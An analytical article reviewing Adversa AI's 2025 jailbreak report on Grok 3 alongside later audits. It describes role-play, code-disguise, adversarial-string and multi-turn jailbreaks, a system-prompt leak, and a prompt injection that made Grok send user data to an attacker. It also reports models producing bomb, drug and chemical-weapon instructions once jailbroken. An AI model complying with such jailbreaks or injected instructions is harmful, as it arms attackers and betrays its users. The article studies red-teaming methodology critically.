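# Adversa AI's February 2025 jailbreak report on Grok 3

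## Grok 3, Adversa AI and the tests it had already run

On 18 February 2025 the security firm Adversa AI published *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming*, a short report on a chatbot model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released the day before. Using simple, familiar kinds of jailbreak, the firm's testers got Grok 3 to explain how to build a bomb, extract an illegal drug and get rid of a dead body. They also got it to reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which a chatbot reads before the user's message.

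A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Adversa had been testing chatbots with much the same small set of jailbreak attacks since April 2024, and had published two rounds of results in the three weeks before Grok 3 came out. The value of the Grok 3 result depends a good deal on how those tests worked.

### Why chatbots refuse, and why a jailbreak works

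Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model receives a system prompt, then the user's message, and its reply continues both. A system prompt can set a tone, rule out topics or specify which sources to rely on, and a small edit to it can change the answers immediately. A week after the Grok 3 launch, Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone, and that for a while Grok did not use sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

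A prompt leak occurs when a user gets a model to reveal its system prompt. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* against treating the system prompt as a secret or a security control. A leak does damage if the prompt contains passwords or if the operator relies on it to keep attackers out. Otherwise a leak matters less, because an attacker could work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by sending messages and reading the replies.

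Refusals also come from training. Once the model has learned language, its developer shows it harmful requests paired with refusals, or lets it answer and rewards it for refusing, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes. This makes refusals more likely but does not reliably remove what the model knows about explosives. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so developers have a reason to limit this training.

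A jailbreak gets a model to share knowledge it would normally refuse to share. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats this as a failure of invariance, in which rewording a request changes the model's answer even though the harmful intent stays the same. *Jailbroken* (2023) provides the standard explanation, which traces the failure to two features of training.

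- **Competing objectives.** Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. If the instructions pull hard enough towards compliance, the refusal loses.
- **Mismatched generalization.** A model learns to handle code, odd formats and obscure styles from a vast amount of text, while its safety training covers far less. A request in an unusual form can therefore be one that the model understands perfectly well but has never learned to refuse.

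The researchers tested this explanation by using both ideas to build new jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds a hypothesis relevant to Adversa's method: attacks that a model blocks individually may succeed when combined, because the combination differs more from the examples in its safety training.

### Grok 3

Musk presented Grok 3 in a livestream on 17 February 2025 and called it "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2", according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported that the model was trained with ten times the compute of previous leading models and ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between rival models' answers. A "Think" button switched on a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem for seconds to minutes before answering.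 At its highest setting, this mode scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

xAI described all of this as an early preview. Both Grok 3 and its smaller sibling were still in training, and Musk told viewers to expect some imperfections, or to wait a week for something more polished. So Adversa tested a beta in its first days. On the other hand, xAI was already offering that beta to paying subscribers of X, Musk's social network.

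In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promoted its chatbot as one that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". At the Grok 3 launch, Musk's team again talked about a chatbot that did not need to be politically correct. This complicates any test that counts refusals, since some of the answers a tester marks as failures may be answers xAI wanted Grok to give. Bomb-making instructions are hard to defend on those grounds, though, and the same 2023 announcement committed xAI to developing "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use".

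Grok 3 is long out of date. Its developer, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

### Adversa AI and its business

Adversa AI is a small Israeli company. The startup database Startupim lists it as founded in November 2021, based in Tel Aviv and employing 11 to 50 people. Alex Polyakov, a cofounder, was chief executive at the time of the Grok 3 report and spoke for the firm in the press, including to Tangermann for *Researchers Find Elon Musk's New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking*. He is now chief technology officer, according to Adversa AI's *About Us*. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) records another Adversa finding about Grok, from August 2026.

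Adversa sells red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The OECD's *Adversa*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes a platform that profiles the threats to a customer's model, audits it against hundreds of known vulnerabilities and simulates attacks to find new ones. More recently, the firm has added software that monitors AI coding agents and blocks dangerous actions.

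A company that sells red-teaming benefits when models fail publicly. Adversa AI's earlier jailbreak articles ended by inviting readers to request red-teaming or book a demonstration, and its home page displayed quotations from press coverage of its research. Polyakov's comment on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which Futurism picked up from Wired, also served as a sales pitch. He said that every model can be broken with enough effort and that anyone who is not continuously red-teaming is already compromised.

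Adversa's commercial interest does not mean its findings are false. The firm published screenshots, along with results in which models blocked everything it tried, which it could have left out if it only wanted to cause alarm. Its commercial interest is more likely to have influenced which models it tested, how quickly it published and how strongly it worded its conclusions.

Red-teaming has limits that money doesn't remove. In *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, Goldman (2025) reported that Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the Def Con hacker conference, thinks a small team will always miss some use or edge case. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure, whereas a successful one proves that a hole exists.

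### The four tests

Adversa AI described its method in *LLM Red Teaming*, published on 2 April 2024. The firm sorted jailbreaks into three approaches and added a test that combines them.

The linguistic approach uses persuasion and role-play. The attacker invents a character or story in which the forbidden answer seems to belong. Adversa picked a less famous variant of a well-known persona prompt because it reasoned that developers might have trained their models to spot the famous one without fixing the underlying weakness.

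In the programming approach, the attacker disguises the request as a coding task, and the model gives the forbidden answer as part of the code or data. This fits the idea of mismatched generalization well, since a model can be fluent in code while most of its refusal training was in ordinary prose.

The adversarial approach relies on how a model represents text internally. Some strings look like gibberish, or look harmless, but the model processes them much as it would a forbidden word or request. Attackers use computation to search for such strings. Researchers had earlier done the same thing to image classifiers, changing pixels until the classifier labeled a picture of one thing as another.

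For the mixed approach Adversa used a combined jailbreak of its own, which it had published in 2023.

Adversa AI used one example of each approach and scored each model out of four. In April 2024 it ran the set against seven chatbots. In the table, "Yes" means the jailbreak worked.

| Chatbot (April 2024) | Linguistic | Programming | Adversarial | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
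| Anthropic Claude | No | No | No | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| Microsoft Bing | No | No | No | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| Google Gemini | No | Yes | No | Partly | 1.5 of 4 |
| OpenAI ChatGPT 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| Mistral Le Chat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| xAI Grok | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 4 |

The older Grok thus tied for last place with the chatbot of the French company Mistral. Its score probably understates how permissive it was, because the testers gave it somewhat different requests from its rivals. In the linguistic test, which used a request for bomb-making instructions, Grok complied without any jailbreak, so the testers switched to a question about child grooming. Grok refused to answer that when they asked it plainly, but answered once they applied the jailbreak. In the programming test, which used a question about how to extract the psychedelic drug DMT, they again moved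 on to more objectionable requests and needed several follow-up messages.

Adversa also scored the tests generously in the attacker's favor. It counted the programming jailbreak as a success against Gemini even though the answer was thin, noting that Gemini had at least not refused.

In the mixed column, Claude and Bing failed to block the combined attack after blocking all three single approaches, as the hypothesis about combined attacks would predict. But each column tested only one prompt, so Adversa's own jailbreak may simply have been better than the others.

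Adversa's choice of attack may explain the failures in the adversarial column. The firm used the best-known attack of this type, and ChatGPT returned an error without attempting a reply. Adversa suspected that OpenAI had blacklisted that string. It noted that other adversarial attacks might still work and that the whole exercise was not a comprehensive comparison.

### The February 2025 round

By early 2025, reasoning models were available, and DeepSeek's R1 was getting most of the attention. Adversa ran its four tests on R1 and published the results on 31 January in *DeepSeek Jailbreak's*. Four days later, it published results for seven models in *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China*.

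The testers kept the questions about the bomb and DMT. For the mixed test, they asked how to hot-wire a car. The old adversarial attack no longer worked, so they replaced it with one from a more recent research paper. They used the new attack to ask for a way to break into a government database. Because the attack changed, the higher success rate on the adversarial test in 2025 cannot show that models had become weaker.

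| Model (February 2025) | Linguistic | Programming | Adversarial | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
| Alibaba Qwen 2.5 Max | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Moonshot AI Kimi 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
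| Google Gemini Flash 2 Thinking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |

The counts in Adversa's text don't match those in its table. In the text, the firm listed two of the seven models, DeepSeek and Qwen, as vulnerable to the programming jailbreak, but the table lists four. The text also contradicts its own count, since just below it the firm described a programming jailbreak of Gemini that took two requests. For the adversarial jailbreak, the text lists four vulnerable models and the table three. Adversa placed Qwen in a "low" security tier, above the "very low" tier of the three models that failed every test, solely because of Qwen's one "No" in the table's adversarial column. If Qwen was the fourth model counted in the text, it belonged in the "very low" tier too.

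The broad split between models that blocked everything and models that blocked almost nothing is better supported, at least for DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all of them worked. Adversa took the split as a sign that Chinese developers had done less safety work than American ones. Google's model doesn't fit that explanation well, though Adversa pointed out that it was experimental and not yet in the public Gemini app.

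The perfect scores at the top of the table are less trustworthy. For comparison, Futurism reported attack success rates (the share of attempts in which a model gives the forbidden answer) of 100% for R1, 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 26% for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. If each attack had an independent 26% chance of success, a model would still block four in a row about 30% of the time (0.74⁴). Llama's result is an even stronger reason for caution, because an earlier Llama had topped Adversa's April 2024 ranking with a perfect score.

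## What the report tested and what it showed

Two weeks after ranking those seven models, Adversa tried the same kinds of attack on Grok 3. It called this a "very simple" red-teaming experiment, which is a fair description. The post consists of a few paragraphs, some screenshots and a verdict, and refers readers to Adversa's April 2024 study for the method. Adversa did not specify which version of Grok 3 it used. ZDNET's article *Yikes* (2025), published the next day, identifies it as the "Grok 3 Reasoning beta", so the testers probably had "Think" mode on.

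### The tests in order

The testers first asked Grok 3 directly for its system prompt and did not get it. They then used what Adversa described only as "advanced tricks" and, by its account, obtained the whole text. Polyakov told Tangermann that the firm's red-teaming platform had found this new flaw. The tricks probably worked, because the plain request had failed. It is less clear that the text was complete, since a model can reveal part of its prompt or make up a plausible one. Adversa did not describe checking the text against the original, though Fortune reported a week later that xAI left Grok's prompts open for users to review.

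For the linguistic approach, Adversa first tried a known role-play jailbreak, and it worked. Grok 3 answered when asked how to make a bomb, extract DMT and get rid of a dead body.

Adversa wrote much less about the other two attacks. Its section on the programming approach contains a general definition and the sentence "Here is the screenshot of one part of it." The same sentence appears in Adversa AI's DeepSeek post, where "it" is a set of instructions for extracting DMT. Adversa may have repeated the DMT request with Grok 3, but the text of this section doesn't name a request or explain what "it" is. The section on the adversarial approach has a definition and screenshots, and its text doesn't name a request either.

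| Test on Grok 3 | Request named in the text | Did a plain request fail first? | Result Adversa gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt leak | System prompt | Yes | Full prompt obtained |
| Linguistic | Bomb, DMT, dead body | Not stated | Worked on all three |
| Programming | None | Not stated | Worked |
| Adversarial | None | Not stated | Worked |
| Mixed | No such test in the post | – | – |

Adversa concluded that Grok 3's safety measures were "very weak" and that "every jailbreak approach and every risk was successful". By "risk" it seems to have meant the harmful thing an attacker wants, such as a bomb. The text gives three results for the linguistic approach and one unspecified result for each of the other two approaches. The quoted sentence is easy to misread as saying that all three approaches worked on all three requests, which would take nine results.

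Adversa added that the test was not an exhaustive ranking. It took most of this closing passage from the DeepSeek post, but left out a sentence saying that a model's security could look different under different attacks, which is an important caveat for a test that used only three.

### What Adversa left out

The report's most serious omission is a control for the harmful questions. To show that a jailbreak works, a tester has to show that the model refuses the same request without it. Adversa reported this check for the request for the system prompt, but not for the questions about the bomb, DMT or the body.

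Grok 3 might have answered Adversa's questions without a jailbreak. In The Register's *X's Grok AI is great* (2024), Polyakov said that the older Grok would explain bomb-making, hot-wiring a car and DMT extraction without one. In the days after Grok 3 launched, Daily Dot reported that its answers had alarmed AI experts, one of whom posted a chat in which Grok described how to make illegal drugs. If Grok 3 would have answered Adversa's questions anyway, the screenshots show a model with few restrictions, which may be worse for the public than a jailbreak, but they don't show how well those restrictions resist attack.

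Polyakov drew this distinction in 2024, when he told The Register that answering questions about bombs and DMT was xAI's choice and that "I can't blame them" for it. He criticized cases where a model refused a request but answered it under a jailbreak, as had happened with the question about child grooming. By that standard, a reader of the Grok 3 post needs to know which requests the model refused by default.

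A report can include this information without fully disclosing the attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a Chinese model for the research group FAR.AI. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and their jailbreak raised that rate to as much as 99.4%.

Adversa also did not report how many attempts it made. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. In August 2026 Adversa did publish a success rate for a different attack on Grok. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026) gave that rate as roughly 40% across about 20 attempts. A tester who retries an attack with that success rate has a 78% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 92% chance in five (1 − 0.6³ and 1 −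 0.6⁵). If a post shows only the successful screenshot, readers can't distinguish such an attack from one that works every time.

The post contains no failed attempts or repeat runs, and Adversa gave no rule for what counts as a success. Adversa had counted Gemini's thin answer as a success in 2024, which shows why a rule would have helped. Adversa also did not report any check of whether Grok's instructions were accurate. The Register had raised the same question about Grok's answers in the 2024 results.

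Withholding working prompts makes sense because readers could copy them. But publishing the number of attempts and the grading rule would have helped readers without helping attackers.

### Three out of three, or three out of four?

Tangermann reported in Futurism that three of the four jailbreak techniques Adversa tried worked on Grok 3, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models blocked all four. This conflicts with the sentence in Adversa's post that uses the word "every". *Yikes* lists three methods and quotes that sentence, so the post already contained it within a day of publication. Adversa still had the sentence on its website in 2026.

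The confusion most likely comes from the missing mixed test. Adversa may have run only three tests on Grok 3, all successful. Either Polyakov, who was emailing with Futurism, or Tangermann may then have compared that result with the four-row table from two weeks earlier. Tangermann's comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic relies on the earlier table, because the Grok 3 post contains no results for those companies.

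Adversa may also have run the mixed test, found that Grok 3 blocked it, and left it out of the post. Both statements could then be true, because Adversa always spoke of three approaches and treated the mixed attack as a combination of them. Every approach could have worked even if the mixed test failed. Leaving out a failure would be out of character, though, since Adversa had published plenty of failed attacks on other models. The mixed jailbreak was also still working on four of the seven models in early February.

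A third possibility is that an old figure was included by mistake. Adversa AI had scored the older Grok at three out of four in April 2024, and one of Polyakov's examples suggests that material from that study reached Futurism. He told Tangermann that simple jailbreaks could make Grok 3 explain how to "seduce kids", an example that is in the 2024 study but not in the text of the Grok 3 post. But he also listed disposing of bodies, which is from the new post, so he wasn't only repeating old results. His testers may have repeated the grooming question on Grok 3 and decided not to publish the answer.

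Press reports had already confused one result involving Adversa. 9to5Mac credited the firm with testing 50 jailbreaks on DeepSeek, but Fortune attributed that test to Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. Adversa's own arithmetic was also unreliable, since the counts in its February study don't match. These explanations are all inferences, and neither Adversa's post nor Tangermann's article establishes which is right.

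The accounts agree that three jailbreaks succeeded against Grok 3 but differ on whether there was also a failure. The answer would affect Grok 3's place in Adversa's ranking. Three out of four would match the scores of its predecessor and of Alibaba's Qwen, which Adversa had placed in its "low" security tier. Four out of four would have put Grok 3 in the "very low" tier with DeepSeek, but no source reports that result.

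### What a handful of successes can establish

For estimating how often jailbreaks work on Grok 3, the missing failure hardly matters, because the sample is tiny either way. Suppose each attack were an independent random draw from all the jailbreaks someone might try, and let *p* be the share that work. A standard way of expressing the uncertainty is the exact 95% interval. Its lower end is the value of *p* at which three or more successes in four would have only a 2.5% chance:

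4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.19.

The upper end is the value at which three or fewer successes would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.99.

So three successes in four fit a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same calculation for other results gives these intervals:

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
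| 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| 8 of 20 | 19% to 64% |

The intervals for three of four and zero of four overlap widely. If Grok 3 and OpenAI's o1, for example, had been equally easy to jailbreak, three successes in eight attempts would all have fallen on the same model about one time in seven. The difference looks more solid when the results are pooled. OpenAI's two models and Claude together blocked all 12 attempts in February, and if all four models had been equally easy to jailbreak, all three successes would have fallen on Grok 3 less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes Adversa used equivalent attacks on Grok 3, which its post leaves unclear.

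The bigger problem is that Adversa chose jailbreaks it knew instead of drawing them at random. In its earlier rounds, these included one it had described as among the most stable of its kind. Cisco's test of DeepSeek was better in this respect because, as Gizmodo reported, the researchers drew their prompts at random from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With hand-picked attacks, the interval doesn't really apply beyond the attacks themselves, and even 29% could be too high as a lower limit for jailbreaks in general.

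A jailbreak's success also depends on what the attacker requests. When the security firm NeuralTrust attacked the later Grok 4, it succeeded 67%, 50% and 30% of the time with requests for three kinds of dangerous instructions, according to SC Media's *New Grok-4 AI immediately jailbroken*. Success with a question about bombs is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed with a question about poisons.

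Even one genuine success proves that the version of Grok 3 Adversa used could produce the forbidden answer and that its safeguards did not always stop it. Adversa also reported succeeding with a known jailbreak before it had tried to invent one. An attacker would have needed no special skill, only access to Grok and a prompt already in circulation. This is a modest finding compared with "every jailbreak approach and every risk", but it is still a bad one for a product already on sale.

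### Were Grok's answers more dangerous?

Polyakov made stronger claims in emails to journalists than the post did. He told ZDNET that Grok's instructions, and sometimes DeepSeek's, were "executable". As an analogy, he said other models might explain how a car engine works, while Grok would explain how to build one. He said jailbroken models from OpenAI and Anthropic typically gave vague outlines.

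If true, this claim would matter more than the count of successful attacks, but Adversa published no side-by-side comparison to support it. Its February tests couldn't have supplied one, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models blocked every attack and so produced no jailbroken answers to compare. Polyakov may have been thinking of other tests, such as those in 2024, when some of the attacks worked on ChatGPT and Claude. Less than three weeks before the Grok 3 report, Adversa had called DeepSeek's DMT instructions the most detailed it had seen from any model, though Grok 3 could have surpassed DeepSeek since then.

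People often argue that this kind of information is available anyway. The Register acknowledged in 2024 that a search engine would probably turn up the same advice eventually, but questioned whether anyone should want AI to spread it further. The argument has some force for questions as widely discussed as Adversa's, but less when a model collects scattered facts, puts them in order and answers follow-up questions. *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, quotes an expert who argued that Grok's information removed the mystery of laboratory work and so "widens the pool of potential users". The expert was discussing chemical weapons, which Adversa's Grok 3 post did not cover.

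The disagreement is about how much Grok adds to what a determined person could find alone. Adversa reported no tests that could help measure this, such as having specialists grade the answers for accuracy and completeness without knowing which model wrote them, or comparing people using Grok with people using only a search engine. The claim that Grok's answers were executable is plausible for a more capable model with weak refusals, but Adversa's evidence for it is an impression from screenshots, and long, confident instructions can still be wrong.

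### "Not Western-grade"

Polyakov also told Tangermann that Grok 3's safety was "on par with Chinese LLMs, not Western-grade security". The best argument against this is Adversa's own table from two weeks earlier, in which Google's Gemini did as badly as the worst Chinese models. Adversa noted that Gemini was experimental, but Polyakov did not make the same allowance for Grok 3, which was a beta.

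France's Mistral did poorly in 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 did poorly in the comparison that Futurism reported, which doesn't fit a divide between Western and Chinese models either. "Western-grade" in Polyakov's sentence really means the standard of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Adversa worded its post more carefully. In its DeepSeek article, it had suggested that R1 might not have had the same safety refinement as its "U.S. counterparts". When it reused that sentence for Grok 3, an American model, it changed the phrase to "competitors". Grok 3 did worse on these attacks than the OpenAI and Anthropic models, assuming the attacks were comparable. Its country of origin doesn't explain why, and it is more useful to compare developers than countries.

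### From jailbreaks to agents

Polyakov's broadest warning was about agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as sending messages. In his example, an attacker emails an agent that answers email automatically, and the message tells it to forward a malicious link to every chief information security officer in the user's contacts. If the agent's model is vulnerable to any jailbreak, he told Tangermann, the agent "blindly executes the attack".

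The danger he described is real, but it is a prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in material it reads, such as an email or web page. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker is whoever wrote the hidden instruction. On 4 February, Adversa had itself listed the two as separate kinds of attack and explained that it had tested only jailbreaks.

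Protection against one doesn't guarantee protection against the other. A model could refuse every question about bombs and still forward the link, because forwarding a link is an ordinary task that need not trigger a refusal. The failure is that the model treats a stranger's text as an order from the user. Conversely, a model that is easy to jailbreak could run inside an agent that asks the user for confirmation before sending anything, or that has no access to the contacts.

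Weak refusals still remove one barrier, because an attacker can put a jailbreak inside an injected instruction when the model would normally refuse the action. But Polyakov was wrong to infer "blindly executes" from "easier to attack".

Adversa later produced much more direct evidence. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that a researcher at the firm had used hidden instructions on a web page to make Grok send a user's personal data to an attacker. This was an actual prompt injection, and it supports the general worry about models that act on what they read. However, according to the success rate given by The AI Downside, the attack failed more than half the time.

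## What larger and later tests of Grok found

A week after Adversa's report, Holistic AI, which sells software for auditing AI models, tried 37 known jailbreak prompts on Grok 3. The model blocked one of them, according to Holistic AI's *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit*, published on 25 February 2025.

### Grok 3 against more prompts

The testers used Grok 3's "Think" mode so they could compare it with other reasoning models. Their prompts came from their own collection and published research. The three they named are all role-play prompts, the type Adversa called linguistic. A language model labeled the answers safe or unsafe, and people then checked the labels. The last column below gives intervals calculated by the same exact method as the earlier ones for Adversa's results.

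| Model | Jailbreaks blocked | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 37 of 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 of 37 | 32% | 18% to 50% |
| xAI Grok 3 | 1 of 37 | 2.7% | 0.1% to 14% |

Unlike Adversa's, this sample is large enough to distinguish weak models from very weak ones. If Grok 3 and R1 were equally resistant, a gap this wide in R1's favor would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the prompts were independent, and a model that fails on one role-play prompt tends to fail on similar ones.

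Testing with old public jailbreaks also favors models already trained to resist them. OpenAI may have seen many of these prompts before, so o1's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new attack. This does little to excuse Grok 3's result, since xAI could have trained against the same prompts.

Like Adversa's report, Holistic AI's audit doesn't show what Grok 3 refused without a jailbreak. For o1 and R1, Holistic AI gave totals over 237 prompts. Subtracting the 37 jailbreaks leaves 200 prompts, on which R1 gave two unsafe answers and o1 gave five. R1 therefore behaved well on ordinary prompts but badly under jailbreaks. Holistic AI listed the same totals for Grok 3 as still to come. The firm also had a commercial interest, since one of its three recommendations for fixing Grok 3 was regular testing on its own platform.

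Akiri, Simpson and colleagues (2025), a mostly university-based team with no such product, ran a broader test. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* compared nine models on 24 categories of harm, from violent crime and weapons to phishing and malware. The team wrote five prompts for each category, 120 in all, and refined them against DeepSeek V3 until 91% worked on it. The prompts disguised harmful requests with techniques such as invented scenarios, false authority and claims of an educational purpose. The team then sent the same prompts to the other models. For Grok, they pasted each prompt into a separate conversation on its website. Experts read the answers and judged whether each crossed a threshold of harm set for its category.

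| Model | Refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (online) | 2% | 90% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3 (open-source) | 4% | 86% |
| Grok 3 | 5% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 39% |

Grok 3 had the fourth-highest rate of harmful answers. The overall rates appear to give the seven cybersecurity categories as much weight as the 17 others combined. If every prompt counts equally, the study's topic-by-topic results imply that Grok 3 gave 96 harmful answers out of 120, or 80%, which still ranks fourth. On violence and weapons, the topic closest to Adversa's questions, Grok 3 gave harmful answers to 16 of 20 prompts, compared with eight for Claude Opus 4 and nine for GPT-4o.

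These rates don't estimate how often jailbreaks work in general, because the team kept prompts that had already worked against one model. Akiri and colleagues acknowledged that this put DeepSeek at a disadvantage and presented their results only as comparisons. The prompts also included a category of ordinary programming requests rather than jailbreaks, which a model failed if it wrote insecure code without a warning.

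Grok 3 was much easier to misuse than OpenAI's models in the university study and in both firms' tests. DeepSeek did far better than Grok 3 in Holistic AI's audit but slightly worse in the university study. The two tests used different DeepSeek models, and only the university team had tuned its prompts against DeepSeek, so the difference between these results may not mean much.

The more important disagreement with Adversa's results concerns the top-ranked models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models blocked all 12 of Adversa's attacks in February, but GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 gave harmful answers to a large share of the prompts in this test. Grok 3 did worse than its main American rivals, but they were less secure than they appeared in Adversa's table. *Babel* (2026), a paper on an automated attack, found a similar pattern, with success rates of up to 95.67% on Grok 3 and between 75.67% and 82.67%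 on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Grok 4 and direct requests

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later NeuralTrust jailbroke it by combining two techniques that spread an attack over several messages. One gradually shifts the tone of the conversation, and the other escalates the request a little with each turn. The attack's success rates of 67%, 50% and 30% were for instructions for an incendiary weapon, an illegal drug and a toxin, respectively. NeuralTrust's first prompts had failed because they were too direct and triggered Grok 4's safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*.

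An independent tester got very different results from Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July. The tester avoided role-play and gradual escalation and mostly just asked, sometimes adding that the request was for educational purposes. Grok 4 gave detailed answers about chemical weapons, a biological agent, illegal drugs and suicide. It often labelled a request as dangerous in its displayed reasoning, then answered it anyway.

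Both accounts can be true, because the two testers asked for different things and safeguards that depend on wording will catch some blunt requests and miss others. The independent tester published examples but no success rates, so it is unclear how often direct requests worked. Still, the examples make the missing control in the Grok 3 tests look more serious, especially because the tester recalled that Grok 3 had also answered some of these requests under some conditions.

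By 15 July, xAI had added filters that blocked some queries about chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm. The tester found that they seemed to work by keyword and did not stop any of the methods in the original post.

Grok 4 also did poorly in tests by the testing company Promptfoo. It passed 24% of the tests on harmful content and user safety, and half of those on security and access control.

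### xAI's own figures

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, contains an admission that bears directly on Adversa's report. The company wrote that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". It did not name Grok 3, but Grok 3 was the generation immediately before.

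According to the same card, xAI had largely fixed the problem. It had put a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt, and added filters that reject some classes of request before the model answers. The table gives xAI's results for Grok 4 and three later models. The later figures come from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Each percentage is a failure rate, so lower is better.

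| Model | Harmful requests, no jailbreak | Jailbreak in user's message | Jailbreak in system prompt | Harmful agent tasks, no jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (API) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 7% | 2% | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent) | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% | 33% |

xAI described its jailbreak test for Grok 4.1 and 4.20 as measuring whether a jailbreak makes the model answer a request it would otherwise have refused. Adversa's report and Holistic AI's audit lacked this control. xAI also used several thousand harmful requests, far more than any outside test of Grok 3.

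On the other hand, xAI wrote the requests, chose the jailbreaks, had another model grade the answers and kept the test set internal. The jailbreaks for Grok 4.1 and 4.20 were also single messages, so they would not have included an attack like NeuralTrust's. A company can get a score near zero by training against the same types of jailbreak it tests with, and xAI did use adversarial attacks in training. The near-zero scores show that Grok learned to resist xAI's jailbreaks, but they don't measure how well it resists an attacker who can try something else.

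xAI's other results support this reading. For Grok 4.20, xAI ran an automated audit that put the model into detailed scenarios and pressed it to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios, and in 32% of the agent scenarios when the system prompt encouraged misuse. For Grok 4.1, the filter for dangerous biology questions missed 3% of them normally and 20% when the testers added a prompt injection.

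### Why these figures do not form a trend

The figures for Grok from February, July and August 2025 each come from a different test, so they do not show that the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 97% to about half and then to almost zero.

xAI's cards aren't fully comparable even with each other. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier cards had reported results for English prompts only, although the test set covered six languages. The apparent rise from 0% to 7% on plain harmful requests may therefore come from the other five languages and not from the model.

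A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend more on the grader than on the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and graded the answers in several ways. An attack that used less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under a grader that checked only for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time under one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

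The number of attempts also affects the results. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many attempts each attack got and how it searched for a working prompt.

In July 2026, the security firm Mindgard found a simple prompt that made Grok produce sexual and violent images, but Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried it, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Testers could therefore report opposite results for the same prompt, depending on whether they count single attempts or eventual successes.

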